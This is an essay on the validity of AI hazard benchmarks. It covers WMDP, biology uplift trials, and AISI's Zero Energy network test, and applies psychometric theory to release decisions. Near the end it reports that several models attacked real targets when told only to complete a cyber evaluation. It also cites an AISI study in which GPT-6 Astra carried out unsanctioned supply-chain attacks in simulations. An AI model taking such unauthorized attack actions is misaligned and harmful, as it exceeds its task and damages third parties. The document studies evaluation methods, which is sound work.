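WMDP belongs to the "unsafe behavior" group of benchmarks. If assuming one shared ability across two benchmarks predicted answers with an AUC of 0.800, assuming separate abilities would raise the AUC to 0.816 when one benchmark tests unsafe behavior and the other tests capability, and to 0.812 when both test capability. By this measure, unsafe-behavior tests are almost as hard to distinguish from capability tests as capability tests are from one another.

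That is suggestive for WMDP, but the group also contains a questionnaire about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and another about advanced AI risks. The 0.016 is an average over all three, so WMDP's own figure could be higher or lower. Because the group's scores ran in the opposite direction from capability, Desai and colleagues had to reverse them before fitting a shared ability.

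Refusals also complicate these results because Desai and colleagues counted them as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of its 1,000 WMDP questions, so it could have scored at most 33.4%, which is not far above chance. Refusals by strong models would tend to hide a link between WMDP scores and general ability, so the true link may be stronger than these data suggest.

All the benchmarks consist of a single prompt and a single reply, so the study provides no evidence about whether WMDP agrees with capture-the-flag tasks or any other test of agents. The sample also does not include the strongest models of late 2026. But the models' age alone does not explain the results, since eight of the nine main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

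Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability when comparing benchmarks. Strong models do better at nearly everything, which alone can make two different skills correlate. The results show that the benchmarks' scores are hard to separate across ordinary models, but not that knowledge and reasoning, or knowledge and hazard, are the same thing.

### Agreement that comes from the format

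The clearest method effect in the study by Desai and colleagues is in bias scores, where the benchmark's design mattered far more than whom the bias was against. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated 0.72 higher, on average, than scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. If tests of gender bias measured gender bias, two of them should instead agree better with each other than either does with a test of racial bias.

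They then looked at a subset of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, which did not include WMDP. They sorted these into multiple choice, short answers that a program matches against a key, and free responses that an AI judge grades. They used a regression to estimate how much higher the correlation between two benchmarks is when they share a format or a concept. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they grouped the formats into just AI-judged tests and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept had no detectable positive effect.

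This second result is weak evidence for a general rule about AI judges. All but one of the refusal tests use an AI judge, and none of the reasoning and comprehension tests do, so a regression can hardly separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal. The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test. It ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, but the analysis of individual answers found that it required a separate ability from the reasoning tests it resembled.

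The bias result is the better warning for hazard evaluations. If one team writes biology, chemistry and cyber questions in the same style, the three scores may agree closely because of that shared design. The correlations between FUSE's defense and harm scores may also reflect the AI judge they share.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks were mislabeled. BBQ, a widely used bias test, might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15. Anyone with scores from several hazard tests could use the same method to check whether WMDP correlates more strongly with them or with tests of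 general knowledge.

### WMDP and general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an older study, gives figures for WMDP by itself. It combined 12 capability tests into one score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which models differ most. Across 26 chat models, that score captured about 71% of the variation in the tests. The study then calculated the rank correlation of each of many safety benchmarks with this score and with the amount of computation used to train each model.

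| WMDP questions | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues print these figures with minus signs because they count higher WMDP accuracy as less safe. GPQA, a graduate-level science exam not presented as a measure of hazard, correlated with the capability score at 0.777, less strongly than WMDP's biology questions did. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other at 0.815.

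The right-hand column is more striking because the amount of computation used to train each model is enough to predict most of the WMDP ranking. Part of the agreement in the middle column could be a method effect, since most of the 12 capability tests are multiple choice, like WMDP. An amount of computation has no question format, so the right-hand column is less open to this objection. A method effect is still possible there, because training with more computation may make models better at multiple-choice exams as such.

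Biology and cybersecurity questions have little content in common, but scores on the two sets would still correlate at about 0.875 × 0.860 = 0.75 if general ability were the only link between them. That is uncomfortably close to the correlation in the invented matrix, where scores on the two exams correlated for reasons that had little to do with their subjects.

These figures come from a very mixed group of models, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest, which has half a billion parameters, and correlations are higher in mixed groups. If the differences in general ability were only a quarter as large and everything else about the scores stayed the same, a correlation of 0.875 would fall to about 0.41. Developers making a marginal-risk argument compare models of roughly equal ability, so WMDP could rank those models quite differently from a general exam. Some of that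 difference might reflect hazardous knowledge, and some would be noise or refusals.

### Knowledge that grows with ability

Ren and colleagues conclude from the correlations that the potential for weaponization increases as models become more capable. They skip the arguments for and against this link because they consider it obvious. Their conclusion is reasonable, since a model that knows more in general will usually know more about pathogens and software flaws, and a good test should measure that.

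The same numbers could also mean that WMDP is largely a test of general capability under a different name. Ren and colleagues warn of this kind of mistake, the "jangle fallacy", in which people believe two things differ because their names do. They don't raise it against WMDP because they are concerned with developers who present a more capable model as a safer one, and a more capable model looks more dangerous on WMDP. The fallacy could still apply, though, if WMDP doesn't measure anything distinct from general capability.

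More correlations from ordinary models can't settle this, because they would be high under either reading. The useful cases are models with more or less hazardous knowledge than their general ability would suggest.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that one unlearning method reduced WMDP scores while largely preserving general capability. That would be impossible if WMDP measured only general ability, so its questions must measure something specific to their subjects. This need not be dangerous knowledge, because the method might have suppressed knowledge of ordinary virology, or made the model worse at answering questions on those topics without removing what it knew.

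Evidence from restricting the training data gives less support to WMDP's makers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI paper, compares the company's downloadable model gpt-oss with its o4-mini. Although gpt-oss had half as much biology-related training data, the two scored about the same on general tests and on biology tests. OpenAI inferred that cutting the data had no substantial effect. General ability may have made up for the missing biology, or the remaining half may have contained nearly everything the tests cover. An otherwise identical model trained with almost no biology would be far more informative.

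The most useful test would be whether WMDP predicts anything that general ability does not. Suppose a set of models also attempts a realistic biology agent task, and general ability correlates with success at 0.80. WMDP's biology questions correlate with general ability at 0.875, so they would correlate with success at 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.70 even if they predicted nothing beyond what general ability predicts. An evaluator who reported that 0.70 as evidence of convergent validity would only be reporting the effect of general ability.

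The standard way to remove it is a partial correlation:

(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between WMDP and the agent task, r₂ between WMDP and general ability, and r₃ between general ability and the agent task. The result is zero if r₁ is 0.70 and about 0.34 if r₁ is 0.80. In the second case, the evaluator would learn something from WMDP that a general exam could not show.

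The partial correlation could be close to zero even if hazardous knowledge is real. In that case, a developer would learn little from WMDP about an ordinary model, because the model's general scores would already indicate the hazard. The test would still be useful for models whose general ability is a poor guide to the hazard, such as a small model trained heavily on biology papers or a large one after unlearning.

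### Ability, size and measurement error

A partial correlation depends on the evaluator having a good measure of general ability. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the usual measures fail to separate ability from model size. The thesis uses the scores of 4,395 downloadable models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles about logic, language and common sense.

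Two existing approaches each leave something out. Factor analysis, which psychologists use to find the few abilities behind many test scores, ignores the size of the AI model. Methods that predict scores from size, or from principal components, treat every quirk of a benchmark as if it were part of an ability. Kearns combines them:

ability = effect of model size + a part that size does not explain

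transformed score = weight × ability + error specific to the task

The full version has several abilities, each with its own weight on every task. The transformation corrects for guessing and for the way percentages bunch up near 100. For a four-option exam such as WMDP, it would be proportional to log((score − 0.25) / (1 − score)). A rise from 75% to 85% then counts as 0.69 units and a rise from 85% to 95% as 1.25, although both are ten percentage points.

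Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variation across tasks. Kearns's model instead found three factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. But when Kearns kept the transformed scores and left out size, the three main factors still explained 41%, 37% and 14%. Nearly all of the change therefore came from transforming the scores, although including size did improve the trade-off between fit and simplicity.

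A simpler analysis in the thesis shows the effect of size more clearly. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts. Size is therefore one reason that tests agree, but much of the agreement remains without it. Kearns's model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than the principal-component method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

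None of the 19 tasks concerns safety. All are multiple choice, so ability can't be separated from skill at that format in the thesis's results. The thesis shows that the structure of "general ability" depends on the scale of the scores. Anyone who subtracts general ability from WMDP scores should check that the result holds on a different scale. Rank correlations between two tests are safer here because this change of scale leaves the order of the models unchanged.

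### Agreement between tests that share a flaw

Published comparisons among biology hazard tests are harder to interpret than those among general benchmarks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* plots models' general and biological capability against a "safety score" for laboratory protocols, and describes a negative relationship. The safety score is the average error rate on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, two tests of how well a model understands protocols, so a model that makes more mistakes counts as safer. The plot therefore compares one set of ability tests with the inverted results of another, which largely explains the apparent trade-off between capability and safety. The plot also can't show which kind of test the protocol scores follow, because the capability score mixes general tests with biology tests.

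Tests that measure different things sometimes give different results, as they should. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes SPIKE-Bench, in which a language model's refusals poorly predicted the functional risk of the protein sequences it generated. A developer who relied on refusal rates instead of testing the sequences would have been misled. The difference is a reason to measure willingness and capability separately, and does not suggest that either measure is faulty.

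High agreement between tests can be more dangerous than low agreement because people may stop checking. Thompson explains that agreement between methods supports a result only to the extent that the methods are independent. For instance, if several predator-prey models reach the same result but all assume infinite populations, the result may come from that assumption. Similarly, risk scores that all count arrests as crimes agree because they share that assumption.

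Even a matrix that meets Campbell and Fiske's conditions can have this problem. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* had three language models rate more than 1,600 Chinese occupations on six types of vocational interest. The average correlation between different models' ratings was 0.949 for the same type and close to zero for different types. But the models had overlapping training data and worked from the same prompt, so the paper treats the result as agreement between models, not as accuracy.

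Hazard tests can share flaws too, such as refusals, questions taken from papers in the training data, or a threat model that omits a step. Suppose that 40% of the variation in scores on each of two biology exams reflects ability, 50% reflects how much of the same published literature a model has memorized, and 10% is noise. The exams will correlate at 0.90, although each correlates with ability at only about 0.63. Suppose also that a third test uses unpublished experiments, and that 90% of the variation in its scores reflects ability and the rest is noise. This test measures ability much better than the other two, but it correlates with each of them at only 0.60, so an evaluator who trusted the majority would discard it.

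## Predictive validity when the outcome is a rare catastrophe

An evaluator with those three exams would not need to count votes if some outcome outside the tests showed which exam was right. Recidivism scores have such an outcome, because courts can wait two years and count how many high-scoring defendants are arrested again. Arrests are a flawed record of crime, but there are thousands of them, so researchers can at least find out whether the score predicts arrests. Evaluators cannot and should not check a weapons test by waiting for attacks.

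Waiting for attacks to happen would be a hopeless way to validate a test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test sorts models into two groups, and each model in the "dangerous" group has a 2% chance per year of leading to a mass-casualty attack, against 1% for the others. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 2,300 model-years of data in each group, and about 69 attacks would have happened by then. Ten years without an attack would also be weak evidence of safety, because it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any annual risk up to about 26%.

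The score also changes the outcome it is meant to predict. A developer who gets an alarming result adds safeguards or withholds the model, so the models with the highest scores may cause the fewest attacks. Courts have a milder version of this problem, since a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail has little opportunity to reoffend.

Predictive validity is much easier to test in medicine. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, point out that hospitals keep records of real diagnoses. A researcher can match the written cases in MedQA, a popular exam-style benchmark, with similar real patients and see whether a model's exam score predicts its accuracy on them. In experiments with clinical data, they report significant validity gaps in popular benchmarks. With enough patients, even a rare and terrible outcome can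 be used to check a measurement. For example, researchers have compared answers to one item of the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire, with later suicide attempts and deaths.

Evaluators of weapons tests have to look for substitutes for the catastrophe, and two of Jacobs and Wallach's types of validity allow this. Predictive validity requires a related outcome that was not part of the test, but the outcome doesn't have to be the catastrophe itself. Hypothesis validity requires only that researchers have good reason to expect some pattern in the scores.

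### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

How good the substitute has to be depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) separate claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, from claims about a construct. If a model does well on olympiad mathematics problems, claiming that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires more evidence than claiming that it can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook.

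The main example in Salaudeen and colleagues' paper is GPQA, the graduate-level science exam. Claiming only that a model will do equally well on more questions of that kind requires showing that the exam covers the subject and that the score holds up in other settings. A claim about other kinds of science questions also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results on those questions, and Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced the exam. A claim about general reasoning needs all of this and construct validity.

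The same exercise works for WMDP.

| Claim based on a WMDP biology score | Kind of claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model will do as well on more questions of this type | The criterion that the test measures | Good coverage, and similar scores in other settings |
| The model can explain why an experiment failed | A different criterion | WMDP scores that predict troubleshooting scores |
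| The model has hazardous knowledge | A construct | Sensible structure, and the right pattern of agreement with other tests |
| Novices complete more laboratory tasks with the model | A different criterion, measured in people | Trials with human participants |
| Releasing the model would make an attack more likely | An outcome too rare to measure | An argument that goes through the construct |

Salaudeen and colleagues emphasize that a test too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. This helps anyone writing up a hazard test, but release decisions depend on the last row. When no criterion is available, they allow arguments that go through a construct. They add that such an argument requires a map of how constructs relate to one another and to observable things, and that AI evaluation mostly lacks one.

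The psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, whom Salaudeen and colleagues largely follow, hold that a test can be valid for a particular use if it reliably predicts the outcome that matters, even when nobody can say exactly what it measures. An evaluator could in principle validate a biology exam by showing that its scores predict laboratory results. But if nobody understands why the scores predict those results, they may stop doing so without warning when developers change how they train models, and hazard tests matter most for new models.

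### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three influential answers, and a hazard score would have to meet different requirements under each.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations with other constructs and with things people can observe. They called this set of relations a nomological network. On this account, an evaluator can write down what should go along with the ability to help build a weapon, such as useful answers to laboratory questions, and check whether the scores relate to those things as expected, without having to say what the ability consists of.

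Messick, and later the measurement theorist Michael Kane, were concerned with the conclusions people draw from a score. For a biology test used in a release decision, those conclusions form a chain:

1. The grader marked the answers correctly.
2. The model would get a similar score on other questions of the same kind.
3. A model that answers such questions well would also give a novice good advice.
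4. A novice with good advice would get further in the laboratory.
5. The model therefore needs extra safeguards before release.

Every step needs its own evidence. Developers usually have plenty for the first two steps and very little for the fourth.

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if the construct it measures exists and differences in that construct cause the differences in scores. By this standard, WMDP would be valid only if hazardous knowledge were a real property of a model and changing it changed the model's accuracy. Correlations don't establish this. The amount of computation used to train a model predicts its WMDP ranking very well, but that doesn't make WMDP a test of computation.

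These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same exam. Suppose memorized papers cause most of the differences in scores, but the scores happen to predict laboratory results. Borsboom would have to reject the exam as a test of ability, while Kane could accept it only for predicting laboratory results.

### The case for a network

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have mainly traced how they do narrow things, such as recalling where Paris is or adding two numbers. He objects that Messick and Kane offer little help in deciding what the construct is. Kane himself thought that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need the support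 of a nomological network, a set of laws that link a construct to observations and to other constructs.

Freiesleben also argues that rich networks are easier to build for models than for people, because a researcher can easily run the same model on another benchmark, while psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs.

Borsboom objects that few psychological terms can get a definite meaning from their relations alone, and that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that if a construct does cause scores, it will also produce correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least a necessary condition. It is not sufficient, though, because two exams that both reward memorization would also fit a network in which their scores should correlate.

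The argument against Borsboom is weaker for hazard tests than for tests of reasoning, because hazardous knowledge consists partly of specific facts, which researchers have had some success in locating inside models. Evaluators might therefore meet Borsboom's demand when they test for knowledge of a particular laboratory procedure. They could hardly meet it for uplift, which is not inside the model because it depends on what people do with the model's advice.

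When an expected relation fails to appear, either the test or the network of expected relations could be wrong, and the data alone don't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for a researcher, but a developer who wants to release a model could abuse it by blaming the test whenever a result is alarming. This would be harder if the developer had stated beforehand which results would count against the test.

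Freiesleben suggests starting from established theories of human abilities, but accepts that a network for language models may turn out different. In biology, the difference could be large, because models have no laboratory experience.

He also accepts that the network account should borrow from Messick and Kane when considering the legal and ethical implications of scores. Hazard test scores already have such implications because companies use them to decide on releases. Evaluators therefore need both a network to establish what a score measures and a chain of inferences from the score to the decision.

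### A small network for a biology test

A network is only useful if its predictions could turn out to be wrong. Three would make a reasonable start for a biology test.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained specialists outscore novices | Novices with internet access do as well | Incomplete: experts have a published score, but it needs a novice score beside it |
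| Removing hazardous knowledge from a model lowers its score much more than its general scores | The score barely moves, or everything falls together | Confirmed for two models and one method |
| Models with higher scores help people more in supervised laboratory tasks | People do equally well whatever the model's score | Barely tested |

The first prediction belongs under hypothesis validity, because everyone already believes that virologists know more virology than other people. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, far more than they would get by guessing. But the published figure covers only experts, so it's hard to tell how much of their score comes from laboratory experience and how much from careful reading. GPQA avoided this problem by comparing experts with non-experts, and Salaudeen and colleagues count the gap as evidence that the exam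 tests specialized knowledge.

Even a large gap would validate the virology test only for people. Beam scored 52% on those questions, more than twice the experts' score, with no hands-on laboratory experience.

For the second prediction, Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They also gave the models MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

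| Model | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 72.6% | 70.6% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so Zephyr lost 84% of its accuracy above chance on the biology questions and Yi lost 89%, while both lost very little on MMLU. This is the closest thing to the kind of experiment Borsboom would want, because the researchers changed something inside the models and the scores changed.

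It is less clear whether Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell too, so the method was not very selective. They also used WMDP to judge whether the unlearning had worked, and a fall in the score can't validate the test if it is also the only evidence that the knowledge is gone. An independent check would be to give people doing laboratory work both the original and the unlearned model and see whether the unlearned one helps them less.

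### Novices in the laboratory

Randomized trials provide the best available outcomes for testing the third prediction. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They did real laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

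Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. None of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

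Zhang describes an OpenAI assessment from August 2025 in which the best models came within five percentage points of estimated human expert performance on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Models with nearly expert scores gave novices no detectable help in finishing the work, though many people would have expected more from those scores.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that on biosecurity-related tasks done at a computer, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study used eight sets of tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

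Both studies tested only novices, and the models they used are well behind those of late 2026.

Together, the studies suggest that question scores predict how well people will answer questions with a model's help, and that the link to laboratory work is much weaker. The third step in Kane's chain looks sound, and the fourth does not. But the laboratory trial can't rule out a substantial effect. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and this one had fewer than 80 per group. A doubling was also the cutoff in the invented definition of meaningful help, so the trial could easily have missed an effect that would count as dangerous under that definition.

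This is an example of the Duhem–Quine problem. Someone who expected high scores to predict laboratory success could argue that the exams miss manual skill, that the network's assumption that novices can follow good advice is wrong, or that the trial was too small. The estimate of 1.4, with its wide interval, is compatible with all three explanations.

Neither study really tests the third prediction, which is about differences between models. To see whether scores track results, researchers would need to run a trial for each of many models with different scores, and even one such trial is expensive. Reflection AI's comparison of Beam and Kimi K3 was the right kind of study, but it included no laboratory work, and one participant accounted for most of the difference. Tests can also understate performance. In ABC-Bench, o4-mini-high did better with a real laboratory robot than its simulated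 score had suggested.

### The Zero Energy test

Cyber evaluators can get much closer to the outcome they care about, because breaking into a network built for testing is still breaking into a network. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest test of this kind is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models took over the network in every run they completed, without human help.

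Earlier AISI networks contained a weakness planted for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted weakness, and experts had reviewed its security. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth run stopped by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost of a success as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

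In Salaudeen and colleagues' terms, the claim that these models can take over this network under these conditions is a claim about a criterion, and the evidence for it is excellent. The models succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. But every run was on the same network, so the runs are much better evidence of the models' reliability there than of how many other networks the models could take over. The conditions also differed from those of a real attack.

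| Condition in the test | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
| --- | --- |
| No security team watching or responding | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start | Easier |
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Easier than for a member of the public, but realistic for someone who has stolen the weights |
| No internet access | Probably harder |
| A smaller network than most companies have, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, since there are fewer ways in but less to search |

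The setup error matters most for the claim that the models can carry out an attack from start to finish. They had no login credentials but started as if an intruder already had a foothold, so the test provides little evidence of how well they can get in from outside. There were also no defenders, so it is unclear whether the models could have avoided detection. However, AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because solving this network shows what the models can do there but not the most they can do.

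### Whether earlier scores had predicted the result

Results on Zero Energy can also serve as the outcome against which older cyber tests are checked. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, an earlier AISI network, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. That network requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours.

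The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was delaying Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in the company's own safety testing.

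| Earlier evidence | What it suggested | What happened on Zero Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model tested | It failed every attempt |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra always succeeded and Sol never did |
| OpenAI's safety testing | Astra had critical cyber ability | AISI concluded that the results support this rating |
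| AISI's expectations for the network | It would remain difficult for a long time | Two models solved it the first time AISI used it |

The tests' predictive record is better than the surprise at AISI might suggest. FrontierCyber ranked the two models correctly, and OpenAI's tests had indicated critical ability about three months before AISI ran its own. OpenAI's rating was a prediction that could have been wrong, because Astra could have failed on a network that OpenAI had not designed.

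The scores did not predict the size of the jump. In the item response equation, a rise from 15% to 38% corresponds to about 1.2 units of ability. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy in all eleven runs, which implies a success rate of at least 76%. If the network behaved like another question on the same scale, GPT-5.6 Sol should have succeeded at least about 48% of the time. This calculation is rough because the challenges vary in difficulty, which makes 1.2 units an underestimate. Completing a network also takes many steps, and small improvements at each step can sharply raise the chance of finishing. AISI adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, so part of the gap may come from elicitation.

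Open-weight models provide another comparison between short tasks and whole networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's 70 separate cyber tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, a whole network. GLM-5.2, another open model, performed about as well as Opus 4.5 there. An evaluator who had seen only DeepSeek's task scores would have overestimated its performance on the network. Relying on Meta's hacking exercises would risk the same error.

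High scores on old exercises can also overstate how well a model would exploit new flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, says the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The model may have seen the older flaws in its training data, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, the rebuilt version better predicts how the model would handle a flaw that defenders have just discovered. Astra's 39% on that version is close to its 38% on FrontierCyber.

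### Real software and real incidents

Real software is a stricter check than any simulated network because nobody designed it for the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while working on FrontierCyber, found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. The older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them. So a model that failed every attempt at Zero Energy could already find serious flaws in products that people use every day, and it would have been a serious mistake to take its failure as reassurance.

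Models have also attacked real organizations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and an espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely, which Anthropic disclosed in the fall of 2025. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services, so it has an interest in describing the threat as urgent. But the Hugging Face case alone shows that these abilities exist outside tests.

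Incidents are much less useful for estimating how often attacks succeed. Nobody knows how many attempts failed, and the cases on record are those that someone noticed and chose to disclose. Incident counts have the same defect as arrest counts used to measure crime, which depend on where the police look. A company that monitors its models closely will report more incidents than a careless one with equally capable models.

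Several models attacked real targets when their instructions were only to complete a cyber evaluation, and these incidents offer a chance to test a prediction. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this behavior in scenarios simulated by another AI model. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. If the simulation is valid, Astra should also cause more real incidents per evaluation, which developers can check in their logs. Confirming this would validate the simulation as a test of what a model tends to do, which is a different construct from what it is able to do.

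If hacking scores predicted the amount of crime, criminals' use of newly discovered flaws should have risen as the scores rose. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a security practitioner's newsletter, reported in September that no such increase had appeared. Attackers use AI for phishing messages and parts of their operations, but most criminals have no reason to look for new flaws because years-old ones still work well enough. Real attacks also tend to be simpler than competition exercises.

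The scores may still be accurate about capability. Crime also depends on what attackers want and how quickly companies fix their software, so an evaluator who validated a hacking test against crime figures would be using the wrong criterion, much as the healthcare designers did with cost. The next version of Zero Energy offers a better criterion, because AISI plans to test separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. If evaluators first recorded how often they expected each model to succeed from each starting point, based on its scores on older exercises, the results could be evidence for or against the validity of those exercises.

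## Consequential validity and the uses of hazard scores

Consequential validity, the most disputed of the seven lenses, covers the effects of using scores. Even if older hacking exercises turn out to predict results on the next Zero Energy, a company could still use the scores in a harmful way.

Fairness researchers adopted consequential validity because much of the harm they study comes from what institutions do with scores. Jacobs and Wallach describe how many US school districts used statistical models of teachers' effectiveness to distribute resources and decide which teachers to keep, often with no way for a teacher to contest the result. Tim Clifford's erratic scores came from this kind of model. Sarah Wysocki, a teacher with excellent reviews, lost her job over a low score. Some schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test.

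One widely used model gave consistently lower scores to teachers at schools with more poor students, non-white students and English learners. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflected existing inequalities than that better teachers avoided those schools. Districts then made the inequalities worse by basing jobs and funding on the scores.

Jacobs and Wallach conclude that nobody should use a measurement in a context where its effects would compromise values people want to uphold. This standard can rule out even a perfect measurement. A kitchen designer may measure a client's standing height exactly, but a counter set by that height will be too high to use if the client uses a wheelchair.

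### The dispute over whether effects belong to validity

The argument for the lens comes from Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, and has roughly four steps:

1. People validate the meaning of a score and the actions they base on it, not the test by itself.
2. The meaning of a score carries values, because words such as "intelligence" and "competence" do.
3. The effects of using a test are evidence about what its scores mean.
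4. Effects are therefore part of validity.

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reject the idea that the consequences of using a test affect its validity. They argue that validity depends only on what causes the scores, not on what people do with them afterwards. Their definition is deliberately narrow, and a test that meets it may still be biased or unreliable.

Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, objects that scores usually have several causes. If practice on similar questions raises people's scores on an intelligence test, most people would doubt the test's validity, even though intelligence still causes some of the differences. Shepard also cites Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black people,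 and the company had no evidence that scores were related to job performance. Even if the tests measured intelligence well, they were not valid for that decision. Shepard argues that experts taught courts and the public to understand "valid" as adequate for a purpose, and cannot now narrow the word's meaning.

The claim that scores carry values also has critics. Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, treat scientific and ethical evaluation as separate tasks. Shepard replies that values already shape how people name a construct, define it and choose which groups to compare. This is hard to deny for hazard tests, since the definition of "meaningful help" depends on a choice of baseline and cutoff. But even if values shape the definition, whether a test measures the construct as defined could still be a question of fact.

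Using effects as evidence is much less controversial. Newton and Shaw accept that effects can support or undermine a claim of validity even if "valid" only means that a test measures what it is supposed to. For example, if a science exam holds back students with poor English, it may partly be testing English. Messick counts a bad effect against validity only if it stems from a fault in the test, such as omitting part of the construct or measuring something else as well. He regards the bad effects of accurate scores as a problem of social policy.

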